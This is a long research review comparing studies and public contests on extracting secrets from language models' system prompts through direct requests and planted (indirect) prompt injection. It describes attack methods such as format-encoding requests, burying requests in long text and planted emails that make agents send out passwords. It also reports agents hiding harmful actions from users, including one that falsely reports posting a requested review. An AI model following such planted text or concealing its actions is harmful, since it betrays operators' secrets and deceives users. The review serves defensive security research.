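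The method can recover real content from a product that has a prompt. The researchers also found a correlation of 0.94 between consistency and similarity to the true prompt as conversations progressed. But all this evidence comes from systems with a prompt, so it can't show how consistent the answers from a model without one would be. Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito had also relied on agreement between attempts, but they trained their estimator on known prompts and measured how often its high-confidence predictions were right.

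Random secrets avoid the problem because a model cannot invent the right one by chance. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, put a random 16-character code in the system prompt of 363 models available through OpenRouter. The prompt told each model never to reveal the code in any form, including translations, riddles and games. The attacker was an AI agent guided by a person, and only an exact copy of the code counted. The researchers obtained the code from 296 models, or 82 per cent. They listed 50 of the other 67 as pending and discarded 17, so not all of them had proved resistant.

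The figure counts every model that revealed the code at least once to a persistent attacker, so it is not a success rate per attempt. It also seems to conflict with *Just Ask*, which reported that embedded secrets were impractical to extract. The choice of targets may explain some of the difference, because the 363 models included many cheap and specialised ones, while the controlled test in *Just Ask* used four leading models. The human guide may have helped too.

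### Why a similar instruction worked better in another test

Li and colleagues tested a plain confidentiality instruction on a chatbot built on GPT-4o and found a much larger effect. Their attack starts from a template of what system prompts usually contain, such as a role, a workflow, tools and an output format. It fills in one part at a time and revises each question based on the previous answer. They scored the extracted prompt by its similarity to the true prompt and by keyword recall, which is the percentage of the true prompt's important terms that the extracted version contains. A language model lists these terms, which include tool names and rules.

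| Work | Measure | No instruction | Plain instruction | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Keyword recall | 49.9% | 14.6% | −71% |
| Li and colleagues | Similarity | 0.814 | 0.726 | −11% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Similarity | 0.719 | 0.676 | −6% |
| Liang and colleagues | Full recovery | 37% | 29% | −22% |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of measure. The instruction had a fairly small effect on similarity in both 2026 studies. Keyword recall fell by 71 per cent because the extracted text had lost most of its specifics, though it still read like a system prompt for the right sort of product. If the shop's prompt contained supplier names and refund limits, an operator would care more about the keyword figure. Zheng and colleagues did not measure keywords, so their extracted text could have lost much more detail than the small drop in similarity suggests.

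Keyword recall does not penalise invented content. In one example, Li and colleagues recovered every keyword from the prompt of a warehouse stock assistant, but their version also gave the assistant responsibilities for quality control and regulatory compliance that were not in the original. An attacker without the original prompt could not tell which parts were accurate.

The attacks also differed in persistence. Li and colleagues say they did not design any of the attacks they tested to get past a defence, and they counted an attack as failed if the service recognised it and refused. The agent in *Just Ask* could try something else after a refusal, up to a limit of 20 attempts. A confidentiality instruction that mainly produces early refusals would therefore look strong in Li and colleagues' test but weak in *Just Ask*. The *Just Ask* test is closer to the situation of a customer at the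 shop, who can keep asking.

No one has measured how much this persistence helps against a protective instruction. The closest evidence comes from an unprotected prompt on Claude Sonnet 4, where Zheng and colleagues compared their full method with an agent that made only plain requests. The plain requests reached a similarity of 0.80 however many attempts the agent had. The full method scored 0.76 after three attempts, 0.87 after five and 0.89 after ten. Choosing techniques adaptively therefore helped only at five and ten attempts, and the gain was modest. It might be much larger when the model refuses the first requests.

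The tests also used different models and prompts. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and the four models in *Just Ask* are newer, so they may respond differently to the same instruction. The difference in prompts probably matters more. Li and colleagues used 150 prompts, some synthetic and some from real services, and many described tools and multi-step procedures. Such details exist only in the prompt, so a model that obeys the instruction keeps them from the attacker. The prompts in *Just Ask* mostly repeated what the models would say about themselves anyway, so obeying the instruction would keep little from the attacker.

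The effect of the instruction also varied between attacks in the GPT-4o test. Simple direct requests recovered 13 per cent of keywords without the instruction and 3 per cent with it. Two older methods that infer a prompt from answers to ordinary questions did slightly better with the instruction, though neither recovered more than 8 per cent.

To find out which explanation matters most, someone would have to run both attacks on the same prompts and models and score them with both measures.

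### Refusals that depend on the form of the request

Plain requests for a short secret now often fail. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports a test of eight models, including Claude Opus 4.6, each with a small secret number in its prompt. The models refused all 160 direct requests, some for the number and some for the whole system prompt. Some models even denied having a secret. A developer who tried only requests like these would conclude that the instruction to keep the number secret worked perfectly.

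In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) tested whether changing the form of a request makes models reveal their system prompts. They wrote 80 system prompts containing sensitive details such as access keys, and kept the 46 whose details no model revealed when asked directly. They then asked seven models to output their instructions in various formats and codes, after checking that each model could produce the format. Another language model judged whether each response leaked anything.

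In the two most common configuration-file formats, leak rates ranged from 50 per cent for IBM's Granite to 96 per cent for GPT-4.1-mini. Codes that disguise the text much more heavily were less effective. Requests for Morse code, for example, led to leaks in at most 20 per cent of cases. The researchers suggest that the models treated the structured formats as an ordinary formatting job. If so, the refusals depended on how a request looked and did not reliably take into account what the answer would contain. If the models had simply failed to recognise disguised text, the heavier disguises should have worked better.

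The leak rates probably overstate the danger to a secret. The judge counted partial and paraphrased instructions as leaks, as well as sensitive details. In the paper's main example, the prompt forbids the model to reveal a key but does not make the rest of the prompt confidential. A model that described this rule and withheld the key would have followed its instructions but still been counted as leaking. The direct requests used to select the prompts also asked for the protected details, while the later requests asked for the instructions as a whole, so the requests differed in content as well as format.

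The wording of the confidentiality instruction also made a large difference to leak rates. Sahu and colleagues had a language model rewrite each prompt with firmer and more explicit rules. Their example rewrite also forbids revealing any part of the key or anything that would help reconstruct it, and gives this rule priority over any user request. The table gives leak rates for one configuration-file format before and after rewriting.

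| Model | Original wording | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96% | 63% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 89% | 54% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 85% | 35% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 77% | 50% |
| Mistral Small | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 61% | 4% |
| Granite 4.0 | 50% | 29% |

These reductions are much larger than the 6 per cent drop in similarity that Zheng and colleagues found, although the two measures are very different. The plain instruction in *Just Ask* was a single polite sentence, so its poor result is weak evidence of what a carefully written instruction can do. However, Sahu and colleagues tested the rewritten prompts with the same requests as before. Small changes to those requests, in one case the addition of a single word, had already changed the leak rate greatly, so an attacker who adapted the requests to the new wording might partly reverse these reductions.

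## Controlled comparisons of the two routes

A customer can ask a model for the discount code directly, and a supplier can hide the same request in an email that the model reads. Both want the same text, so it should be possible to measure which of them a confidentiality instruction stops more often. Success rates from separate studies can't show this, because the studies differ in their models, secrets and attacks. Evertz and colleagues come closer than most to a controlled comparison, since they attacked the same models through both the user's message and data that the models read. They first posted their paper in 2024 and later revised it to focus on agents, which are models that call tools and act on the results over several steps.

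### One secret and four tools

Evertz and colleagues gave their agents access to email, notes, a calendar and cloud storage. They filled these tools with 64 everyday entries and one entry that contained a secret string and described it as secret. The system prompt told the agent never to disclose confidential information. Because a model's behaviour can depend on the exact wording of such a prompt, the researchers adapted 20 prompts from an online game and used Llama 3.1 70B to write variations, bringing the total to 2,000.

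One study used ten agents built from six models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Six agents used ReAct, which prompts an ordinary model to alternate between reasoning and tool calls. The other four used versions that the models' developers had trained to call tools.

In the baseline test, the user's message openly asked for the secret, and every tool contained it. Most models leaked it in 1 to 7 per cent of attempts, but Llama 3.1 70B did so in 39 per cent.

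In the attacks through tools, the user asked for something ordinary, such as the topic of a calendar event, and a tool returned data containing a planted instruction. The researchers used 14 attack types. Some encoded, translated or split up the instruction, some relied on role-play, and some imitated the markers that separate one speaker's text from another's. The researchers tested 20 arrangements of tools, four with a single tool and 16 that varied which tool held the planted text and which held the secret. They made 100 attempts per arrangement and excluded the trials in which a tool call failed, about 10 per cent of the total. Leakage rose for every model, by a factor of 1.3 for Llama 3.1 70B and by as much as 8.0 for Gemma 2 27B.

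These factors do not mean that planted instructions are up to eight times as effective as typed ones, because the baseline used a plain request while the planted attacks used 14 requests that were more elaborate. Disguising a request can make a large difference by itself, as Liang and colleagues found with a small Llama-2 model. The secret was also in every tool in the baseline but in only one during the attacks.

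A smaller demonstration in the same paper had a far higher success rate. Evertz and colleagues connected two Llama 3.1 models to Google Mail and Google Drive, stored a four-digit password in a file, and planted one malicious email. Each model emailed the password to the attacker in 99 of 100 attempts. The researchers set the models to generate text with almost no randomness, so 100 repetitions of one email provide little more evidence than one attempt per model. The demonstration shows that the attack can work from planted email to outgoing message, but it is poor evidence of how often a typical attack would succeed.

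### Moving the secret

Evertz and colleagues then ran two tests to find out whether the leaks came from the models or the tools. In the "model isolation" test, they removed the tools, put a random four-digit secret in the system prompt, and used all 14 attack types on two Llama 3.1 models. The 8B model leaked the secret in 14.6 per cent of attempts and the 70B model in 22.4 per cent. Neither leaked it in response to 100 harmless questions.

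In the "tool isolation" test, the agent had one tool, which contained the secret. Leakage was 20.3 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and 63.0 per cent for Llama 3.1 70B. The paper concludes that adding even a single tool makes an agent substantially more vulnerable.

The attacker's text was in the user's message in both tests, and only the location of the secret changed, so this is not a comparison of direct and indirect attacks. In the clothes shop, the same customer would attack twice, once with the discount code in the system prompt and once with it in a file that the assistant could open.

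The larger model's increase is large, but the experiment does not show what caused it. Evertz and colleagues suggest that the cause is how developers train models, teaching them to follow rules and to use tools separately, which leaves gaps between the two. The requests also changed, because they had to tell the agent to use the tool. The paper's example asks for the contents of a named file, which is an ordinary request and does not mention a secret. If refusals depend partly on how a request looks, as Sahu and colleagues' results suggested, this change alone could make such an attack succeed more often.

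The paper's introduction also says that tools raise the risk of leakage "even in the absence of an attacker". The isolation tests do not support this, because the tool test as described consists entirely of attacks, and the harmless questions went to models without tools.

### Four variables that comparisons mix

A test can vary the channel that carries the attacker's instruction, where the operator keeps the secret, how the request is disguised, or how the secret reaches the attacker. The table shows the first three for each test by Evertz and colleagues, with the results for Llama 3.1 70B.

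| Test | Channel | Place of the secret | Request | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email demonstration | An email | A file in cloud storage | One planted text | 99% |
| Plain-request baseline | User's message | Every tool | Plain | 39% |
| Attacks through tools | Data in a tool | One tool | 14 attack types | About 51% |
| Model isolation | User's message | System prompt | 14 attack types | 22.4% |
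| Tool isolation | User's message | The only tool | 14 attack types | 63.0% |

The figure of 51 per cent is the baseline of 39 per cent multiplied by 1.3. This figure allows a rough comparison of channels, because the attacks through tools and the tool-isolation test both used the 14 attack types against a secret in a tool. For this model, planted instructions did no better than typed ones, and possibly worse. The evidence is weak, since the agents had different sets of tools and the two averages may come from different versions of the model, but it suggests that disguise could account for much of the rise over the baseline.

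The exit route is harder to compare. The paper's formal definition requires a message that the attacker can observe, but its working test is whether the model's answer contains the secret. When the instruction came from a tool, that answer may have gone only to an innocent user, so the rate for attacks through tools may include disclosures that never reached the attacker. The email demonstration avoids this problem because it counted only passwords that the agent sent out.

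*Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) uses a stricter measure across 20 scenarios. An attack counts as successful only if a target string appears in the details of an action, such as sending an email or searching the web, so text that only the user sees does not count. However, the list of actions also includes deleting files, which would not deliver a secret to anyone.

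Evertz and colleagues tested six models from 2024 with downloadable weights, running them all in a compressed 4-bit form. In the attacks through tools, Llama 3.1 70B leaked 7.8 times as often as the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B. They suspected that the smallest models looked safe only because they struggled to use the tools. The tool-isolation test supports this, since the 1B model leaked the secret in 50 per cent of attempts when it had only one tool to use.

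The link between a model's capability and its vulnerability has changed. Yi, Kiciman and colleagues tested 25 models in *Benchmarking and Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023) and found that the more capable ones followed planted instructions more often. Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues tested 34 models in *Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) and found that newer and more capable ones were generally more secure. The leak rates in Evertz and colleagues' paper are therefore a poor guide to current leading models.

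### An experiment that would isolate the channel

A matched experiment would use the same attack text in every trial and change only its channel. In the shop example, researchers could put a random code in the system prompt and instruct the agent not to reveal it to anyone, including the user. The user would always ask for a summary of the same email. The attack text would come at the end of the user's message in half of the trials and at the end of the email in the other half. The agent would have the same tools in every trial, and the attacker would get the same number of attempts through each channel and could not revise the text.

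For each trial, the researchers would record whether the agent read the attack text, whether the code appeared in any output, and whether the code reached the attacker. They could then distinguish a model that resisted the attack from one that never opened the email, and a disclosure from a completed theft.

They would also need to run every trial without the confidentiality instruction. If the leak rate through channel $c$ is $p_c$ without the instruction and $q_c$ with it, the share of leaks that the instruction prevents is

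$$E_c = 1 - \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

Suppose the instruction reduces leaks from 80 to 8 per cent for typed requests and from 20 to 4 per cent for planted ones. It then prevents 90 per cent of typed leaks but only 80 per cent of planted ones, even though planted requests still obtain the code half as often. Researchers who tested only prompts with the instruction would see just the 8 and 4 per cent rates, and could wrongly conclude that the instruction works better against planted requests.

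Words that seem natural in a chat may look odd in an email, so a second round could let attackers write for each channel, with equal time and practice attempts. The first round, using identical text, would measure the effect of the channel itself, and the second would give a closer estimate of the risk from a capable attacker.

Bazinska and colleagues classify attacks separately by how they arrive and what they aim to achieve. This is a good basis for comparing the two routes, but their benchmark was not designed to keep other conditions the same. Its direct extraction cases target a cycling coach's system prompt and a shopping agent's list of tools. Its planted attacks target a user's chat history and a legal assistant's confidential data. They also selected the strongest attacks for each application separately. A difference in scores between the routes could therefore come from the application,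 the secret or the quality of the attacks.

### The same text in a message and in a file

*Where You Inject Matters* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a matched comparison of the two routes, though it does not involve a secret. The study gave a coding agent running GPT-5.4 legitimate programming tasks and added the same unwanted instruction either at the end of the user's message or in a file that the agent read while working. The table shows how often the agent carried out six of the seven unwanted tasks, counting only trials in which it had read the instruction. The seventh, fetching a risky website, almost never succeeded.

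| Unwanted task | User's message | README file | To-do file | Code file | Data file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List every file for later collection | 100% | 86% | 61% | 19% | 30% |
| Write a database query with a security flaw | 100% | 79% | 59% | 11% | 28% |
| Copy the system's account file | 100% | 17% | 0% | 2% | 5% |
| Write code that selects applicants unfairly | 100% | 0% | 4% | 10% | 5% |
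| Add a destructive shortcut command | 67% | 0% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Delete the system's account file | 66% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Moving the instruction to copy the account file from the user's message to a README reduced the success rate from 100 to 17 per cent. But tool descriptions, which the agent receives along with its instructions, were about as effective as the user's message. An average rate for "indirect injection" therefore depends heavily on which outside sources a study includes.

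The gap could be much smaller for a protected secret than it is in this table. A user is normally entitled to ask a coding agent for a list of files, so the agent should comply. But if the operator has told the model not to give a code to anyone, the user has no authority to demand it. The model may still give the user's message more weight than a file, but the confidentiality instruction conflicts with a request from either source.

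Guo and colleagues also examined how planted instructions failed, using a separate set of everyday tasks such as banking and travel booking. GPT-5.4 ignored the planted text in 67 per cent of failed attacks and explicitly rejected it in 33 per cent. The older GPT-4o explicitly rejected it in less than 1 per cent of failed attacks. A researcher who measured resistance by counting refusals would therefore miss most of it.

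The study is also a better guide to current models than the Llama 3.1 results are. With one fixed attack text, GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 followed planted instructions in at most 2.6 per cent of trials in each of three test environments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro followed them in 67 per cent of the coding trials. However, a low rate against a fixed text can rise sharply when the text changes. Three standard attack texts failed against GPT-5.4 in all 30 test cases, but text from a model that the researchers had trained to write attacks succeeded in a third of them.

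### Burying a request in a longer prompt

When the customer hides her request in a long letter of complaint, only the surrounding text differs from an open request, and it could affect her chances in two opposite ways. The model might overlook her request, or it might act on the request without recognising it as an attempt to get the code. If $a$ is the probability that the model acts on the request, and $b$ is the probability that it then discloses the code, her chance of success is

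$$p = a \times b$$

For example, a model might notice every open request and disclose the code in 2 per cent of attempts. If burying the request reduces the share of requests the model notices ($a$) to 60 per cent and raises the share of noticed requests that lead to disclosure ($b$) to 5 per cent, the leak rate rises to 3 per cent. If $b$ stays at 2 per cent, the leak rate falls to 1.2 per cent.

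Zhang and colleagues, whose early study attacked unprotected prompts, expected position to matter. Their attacks came at the end of the conversation. They suggested, but did not test, that a product could insert the user's query into the middle of an instruction, which would "likely make prompts more difficult to extract". In that design the operator's words follow the attacker's, whereas the customer writes all the text around her request. Even if they are right about unprotected prompts, the result might not apply to protected ones. When a prompt has no confidentiality instruction, $b$ is already high, so burying a request can do little except reduce $a$.

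*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, 2024), an early set of security tests from Meta, tests whether models can be made to break rules in their system prompts, such as an instruction to keep a secret key private. One of its 15 techniques, "information overload", surrounds the restricted request with a large amount of other material so that the model might overlook it. Across all techniques, the models failed between 26 and 41 per cent of the tests. This range can't show whether the extra material helped, because it combines buried requests with translations, encodings and open commands, and includes rules that have nothing to do with secrets.

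The tests also put third-party text into the user input, so the overall rate combines results from different attackers as well as different techniques. Bhatt and colleagues left out multi-turn attacks, such as a customer rewriting her letter after each refusal.

### Position and surrounding length

Most evidence on the position of instructions comes from those that a third party has planted in a document. In their BIPIA benchmark, Yi and colleagues put such instructions at the beginning, middle or end of emails, web pages, tables, news articles and code. On the four models for which they compared positions, instructions at the end worked best, followed by those at the beginning and then those in the middle. They suggested that models learn to give more weight to text at the end because instructions often come there in training examples.

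Another of their results fits the idea that later text can weaken an attack. Across the 25 models, planted instructions succeeded in about 20 per cent of summarisation tests but only 6 to 8 per cent of tests with questions about emails, web pages or tables. The user's question came after the document in the question tests, while no user text followed it in the summarisation tests. The tasks differ in other ways too, so the result supports Zhang and colleagues' conjecture only indirectly.

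Later studies agree that the end is a strong position for a planted instruction, but they disagree about the middle. *LongPIBench* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested planted instructions in documents of thousands or tens of thousands of tokens. The table compares its results for Llama 3.1 8B with those of Guo and colleagues, who used GPT-5.4 for the coding and workplace tasks and GPT-4o for the everyday tasks.

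| Work and task | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues: review a paper | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues: screen a CV | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Liu and colleagues: summarise emails | 62% | 71% | 70% |
| Liu and colleagues: review code | 53% | 85% | 87% |
| Guo and colleagues: coding | 12.6% | 11.1% | 13.0% |
| Guo and colleagues: workplace apps | 2.3% | 3.3% | 5.7% |
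| Guo and colleagues: everyday tasks | 39.5% | 40.1% | 51.2% |

In the code reviews, moving the instruction from the first line to the middle raised success by 32 percentage points. The differences for email summaries were within the margin of error, which can be nearly 10 points either way. Moving an instruction from the middle to the end made no clear difference in any of Liu and colleagues' tasks, but it added 11 points in Guo and colleagues' everyday tasks. Placing an instruction in the middle therefore does not reliably reduce the attacker's success, at least when the instruction competes with an ordinary task and no rule protects a secret.

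Position can also mean the point in a longer job at which an agent meets the text, and no simple rule about early or late placement fits all the results. In *ToolHazard* (2026), attacks worked better when the agent met them at an earlier step, but also when they appeared in a later field of a single tool response. *VPI-Bench* (2025) tested malicious text in screenshots and found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was more vulnerable to text it saw late, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more vulnerable to text it saw early. Guo and colleagues had GPT-5.4 read four sources in every possible order across 1,440 runs and found little difference.

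The same planted instruction can succeed more or less often depending on how much text surrounds it. Liu and colleagues gave models the abstract of a paper, the abstract and two sections, or the whole paper. Without a defence, Llama 3.1 8B followed the planted instruction in over 90 per cent of cases at every length. A version of the model trained to ignore such instructions followed them in 0 per cent of cases with the abstract alone, 2 per cent with the abstract and two sections, and 78 per cent with the whole paper.

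The last figure needs correcting. All the results that Liu and colleagues list for whole papers match their averages across four tasks, to the nearest percentage point. Their separate result for the trained model on whole papers is 100 per cent, which makes the effect of length even larger. The researchers do not know the cause. The extra text may have diluted whatever signal the trained model used to recognise untrusted instructions, or it may have changed the relative positions of the instructions.

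Guo and colleagues found a different pattern when they varied the length of the job. GPT-5.4 followed planted instructions in 24 per cent of trials with one programming task, but in 11 per cent with four or five. The length of the file containing the instruction had no clear effect, although they compared only 15 files. These results do not necessarily conflict with Liu and colleagues' findings, because a long job gives an agent more legitimate work to do, while a long document mainly gives it more to read.

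Planted instructions may also be slightly harder for a filter to detect in the middle of a text. The detector in *Defending against Indirect Prompt Injection by Instruction Detection* (2025) was less accurate for instructions in the middle than for those at the beginning, but always by less than half a percentage point.

The trained model's failure on long papers is probably the most relevant result for the customer's letter, because a confidentiality instruction also depends on learned behaviour that might weaken in a long prompt. But Liu and colleagues' planted text asked for a favourable review, which no rule in the prompt specifically prohibited. There is no known matched test of a buried request for a protected secret. Such a test would send the same request alone and inside harmless letters of several lengths, vary its position in each letter, and compare leak rates with and without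 the confidentiality instruction.

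## What public contests show

Most controlled tests use attacks that researchers wrote in advance, whereas a real attacker who fails can try something different. Public contests let hundreds of people keep trying new attacks, usually for prize money, so they better show what persistent people can achieve. But the players decide which models and tasks to attack and how often, so success rates depend on the contest's rules as well as the models.

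### Early contests over a secret in the prompt

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) describes an online game in which each player guarded a pretend bank account with a prompt for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The prompt had to make the model output "access granted" when someone entered the player's access code, and refuse access otherwise. Other players typed attacks without seeing the prompt or the code. The researchers released 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences.

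An attacker could win by extraction, getting the model to reveal the code and then entering it, or by hijacking, getting the model to grant access without the code. Extraction was possible because many players had written the code into their prompts. The game placed each attack between two pieces of the defender's text, a layout that Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito thought would make prompts harder to extract. Players still found about 3,900 distinct attacks that seemed to work, 2,326 of them extractions. Without testing the same attacks in another layout, we cannot tell whether this one helped.

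Toyer and colleagues also tested other models on extraction attacks that had already worked against at least two of three reference models. GPT-4 resisted them best. The Llama 2 chat models did much worse against extraction than against hijacking, apparently because their long, helpful refusals contained pieces of the prompt they were declining to reveal. The tests used only strong attacks, so they don't measure how often an ordinary attack works.

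*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest held at a machine learning security conference. Attackers tried to extract six random characters from the system prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama-2 70B. Defending teams could add instructions, a program that altered the model's replies, and a second language model that edited them. The organisers rejected defences that made the model useless for other tasks, which left 44 of the 72 submitted. Attackers could practise on each defence as much as they liked before a scored round.

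The attackers' success rate depends on whether one counts chats, defences or pairings of an attacking team with a defence. Attackers extracted the secret in only 5,461 of their 137,063 chats (4 per cent), but they broke all 44 defences at least once. The released data contain 1,186 pairings, of which 610 (51 per cent) included at least one success. Pairings averaged 116 chats, so if every chat had had the same independent 4 per cent chance of success, nearly every pairing would have included one. Some defences were evidently much harder to break than others, and some teams were much better or more persistent.

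Attacks succeeded more often in longer conversations. About 3 per cent of chats with a single attacker message produced the secret, compared with about 11 per cent of those with four to seven messages (calculated from the published shares). Part of this difference may arise because players kept talking when an attack seemed to be working.

The defenders had an unusually easy job because their programs could search each reply for a short string known in advance. Attackers got around this by having the model output the string in altered forms. Some also used the defences to check their guesses, because a reply could change when it contained the real secret. The contest used models from 2023, so it is better evidence of how attackers adapt than of how well a current model keeps a secret.

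### The Gray Swan contest of 2025

The largest contest to cover both routes ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Gray Swan, an AI security company, hosted it, and the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers sponsored it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the results. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 simulated jobs, such as medical clerk, shopping assistant and calendar manager. The participants caused more than 62,000 policy violations and shared $171,800 in prizes.

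In every scenario, the agent had a system prompt and simulated tools, and the player had a goal. Players attacked directly by chatting with the agent, or indirectly by writing text that the software inserted into something the agent read, such as the description of a local event. A program judged submissions when a tool call or a particular string was enough to decide the result, and a majority vote of three language models decided the others. Some submissions were judged both ways. Players could appeal to a stronger model and then to a person at the UK institute.

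The table gives the paper's success rates by route, with the ratio between them added.

| Type of violation | Direct | Indirect | Indirect ÷ direct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breach | 7.8% | 29.8% | 3.8 |
| Prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% | 3.3 |
| Prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 8.8 |
| Conflicting objectives | 7.0% | no cases | – |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% | 4.8 |

Indirect attacks succeeded 3.8 times as often as direct ones at breaching confidentiality, 3.3 times as often at eliciting prohibited content, and 8.8 times as often at causing prohibited actions. The ratio for actions is higher than the ratio for confidentiality mostly because direct attacks caused prohibited actions less often than they breached confidentiality. If direct attacks had done both equally often, at the rate for confidentiality, the ratio for actions would have been 4.7.

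The paper does not explain this pattern, but its published scenarios suggest a possible reason. In several direct action scenarios, the player had to elicit behavior that a model's general safety training also discourages, such as getting a shopping agent to buy a gun for a user identified as 14 or getting an agent to send spam promoting a fraudulent cryptocurrency. Private information, like the discount code, may be protected only by the operator's rule, which would make direct attacks on confidentiality easier.

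The indirect action scenarios may have been unusually easy for the opposite reason. In the printed example, the planted text had to make a calendar assistant delete all of the user's events for 2025. The system prompt lists deleting events among the assistant's duties, and the user could legitimately have requested it, so the attack only had to convince the agent that the user wanted the events deleted. A planted request for private data would also have to overcome any rule against disclosing that data, which could explain why indirect attacks breached confidentiality somewhat less often than they caused prohibited actions.

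### How far the two routes can be compared

The table does not establish that confidentiality instructions fail about four times as often against planted text as against a direct request, mainly because the two routes had different scenarios. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* says that the organisers encouraged both kinds of attack in all scenarios, but each of the five it prints in full is labelled either direct or indirect. The only confidentiality scenario among them is direct. Its agent can look up the records of 100 patients, and the player must obtain another patient's record. The system prompt explicitly forbids this twice, by restricting the lookup tool to the current user and by banning disclosure. None of the five scenarios shows what rule, if any, the planted attacks on confidentiality had to overcome.

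The patient's record is also in a database, whereas the discount code in the shop example is in the system prompt. Evertz and colleagues found that moving a secret from the prompt to a tool nearly tripled leakage from one model, so this difference could matter a great deal. Three of the five printed prompts tell the agent never to reveal the system prompt. But the players in those scenarios had other goals, such as raising the price of insulin, so their results don't measure whether the agents followed that rule.

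Players also chose their own targets, and the prizes rewarded the number of successful breaks as well as speed. This gave players a reason to keep attacking any weak scenario they found, which would raise the average for whichever route had more weak scenarios. Some attack texts needed only minor changes to work elsewhere. When the organisers tried one of these on Gemini 1.5 Flash, it produced violations in 58 per cent of all scenarios.

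The rates are also per session, and a session could include several attempts. If a single attempt on confidential information had the same chance of success by either route, indirect sessions would need about 4.4 times as many attempts as direct ones to produce the whole gap between 7.8 and 29.8 per cent. A difference that large seems unlikely, but the published rates don't include the number of attempts by route. Per attempt, the overall rate was 3.4 per cent (62,000 violations in 1.8 million attempts), compared with 12.7 per cent per session. Zou, in the talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, gave a figure of one violation in every 25 chats, or 4 per cent.

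The website immediately showed players how the agent responded to their planted text, so they could revise the text and try again. The supplier in the shop example lacks this advantage. The contest therefore measured indirect injection without one of its main practical difficulties.

The judges also made mistakes. In a scenario where the agent must not write French, one player had it repeat "week-end" 100 times, and the automated judge accepted this. Another player convinced the sales agent that its insulin was ten times as concentrated as usual, which made a tenfold price seem fair, but the goal required the agent to overcharge knowingly. The organisers found these cases when they manually checked some submissions, and they give no overall error rate.

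Guo and colleagues found the opposite ordering. They gave GPT-5.4 the same text by both routes, and the agent obeyed it far more often in the user's message than in a file. The two results are compatible because the requests differed. Guo and colleagues asked for things that a user could normally request, so the user's authority helped the direct attack. In the contest, direct attackers usually asked for something the operator had forbidden to users, while at least some indirect attackers asked for something users were allowed to do. Neither experiment measured the ratio of direct to indirect success for a secret that nobody outside the shop may have.

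The contest showed that planted text could make the leading agents of early 2025 disclose private information, and that it often did so when attackers could practise. Players also broke every model with direct requests.

### Hiding a successful attack from the user

Gray Swan's next large contest covered only indirect injection. In March 2026, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues published *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, which analysed 271,588 attempts by 464 people on 13 models. Of these attempts, 8,648 (3.2 per cent) succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Players found at least one successful attack on Gemini in all 37 scenarios of the main rounds, and on Opus in 13 of them.

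In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent carried out a harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign that anything was wrong. The organisers required concealment because users tend to read the final answer and skip the long record of tool calls. A program checked the action, and a language model scored the answer from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, with a pass mark of about 7. Of the 41 scenarios (including four from a pilot round), seven checked only the action and two checked only the answer.

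"No sign" can mean that the answer hides the planted instruction, or that it hides what the agent did. The published examples include both:

- A coding agent finds a destructive command in a comment in a build file and runs it. The agent passes if it presents the command as routine maintenance. The user learns that the command ran, but not that an attacker wrote it.
- An email assistant marks a message about a contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user learns about neither the instruction nor its effect.
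- A shopping assistant posts a one-star review and tells the user that it posted the five-star review he wanted. The answer hides the effect with a false statement.

Dziemian and colleagues say their criteria always included hiding both the harmful action and the injection. The build-file example doesn't fit, because its scoring guide gives top marks to an answer that openly presents the command as helpful.

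Suppose the supplier's email makes the clothes shop's assistant send him the discount code. If the assistant tells the employee that it has "confirmed the order terms with the supplier", it has hidden the instruction but not the effect, because she knows that a message went out and can check it. If it mentions only the morning's mail, it hides the effect too, and she has no reason to look. The attack can hide its effect only if the assistant has a tool that can send the code. If the supplier depends on the employee to forward the summary, the code has to appear in the summary, where she can see it.

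The second requirement also lowers the success rates, more for some models than for others. The paper reports what share of the attacks that completed a harmful action also passed the check on the answer. Dividing the overall rate by this share gives a rough estimate of how often each Claude model carried out the action at all.

| Model | Carried out the action | Of these, also passed the check on the answer | Counted as successful |
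|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | about 16% | about 53% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | about 3% | 42% | 1.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | about 3% | 37% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | about 2% | 24% | 0.5% |

The estimates are approximate because not every scenario used both checks, but they suggest that Claude Opus 4.5 carried out the attacker's action at about four times its headline rate. In most of those cases, its answer then failed the check, for example by mentioning the suspicious instruction. The larger figure matters more to an operator worried about a secret, because a code that has reached the supplier has leaked even if the employee finds out, though the shop can then replace it.

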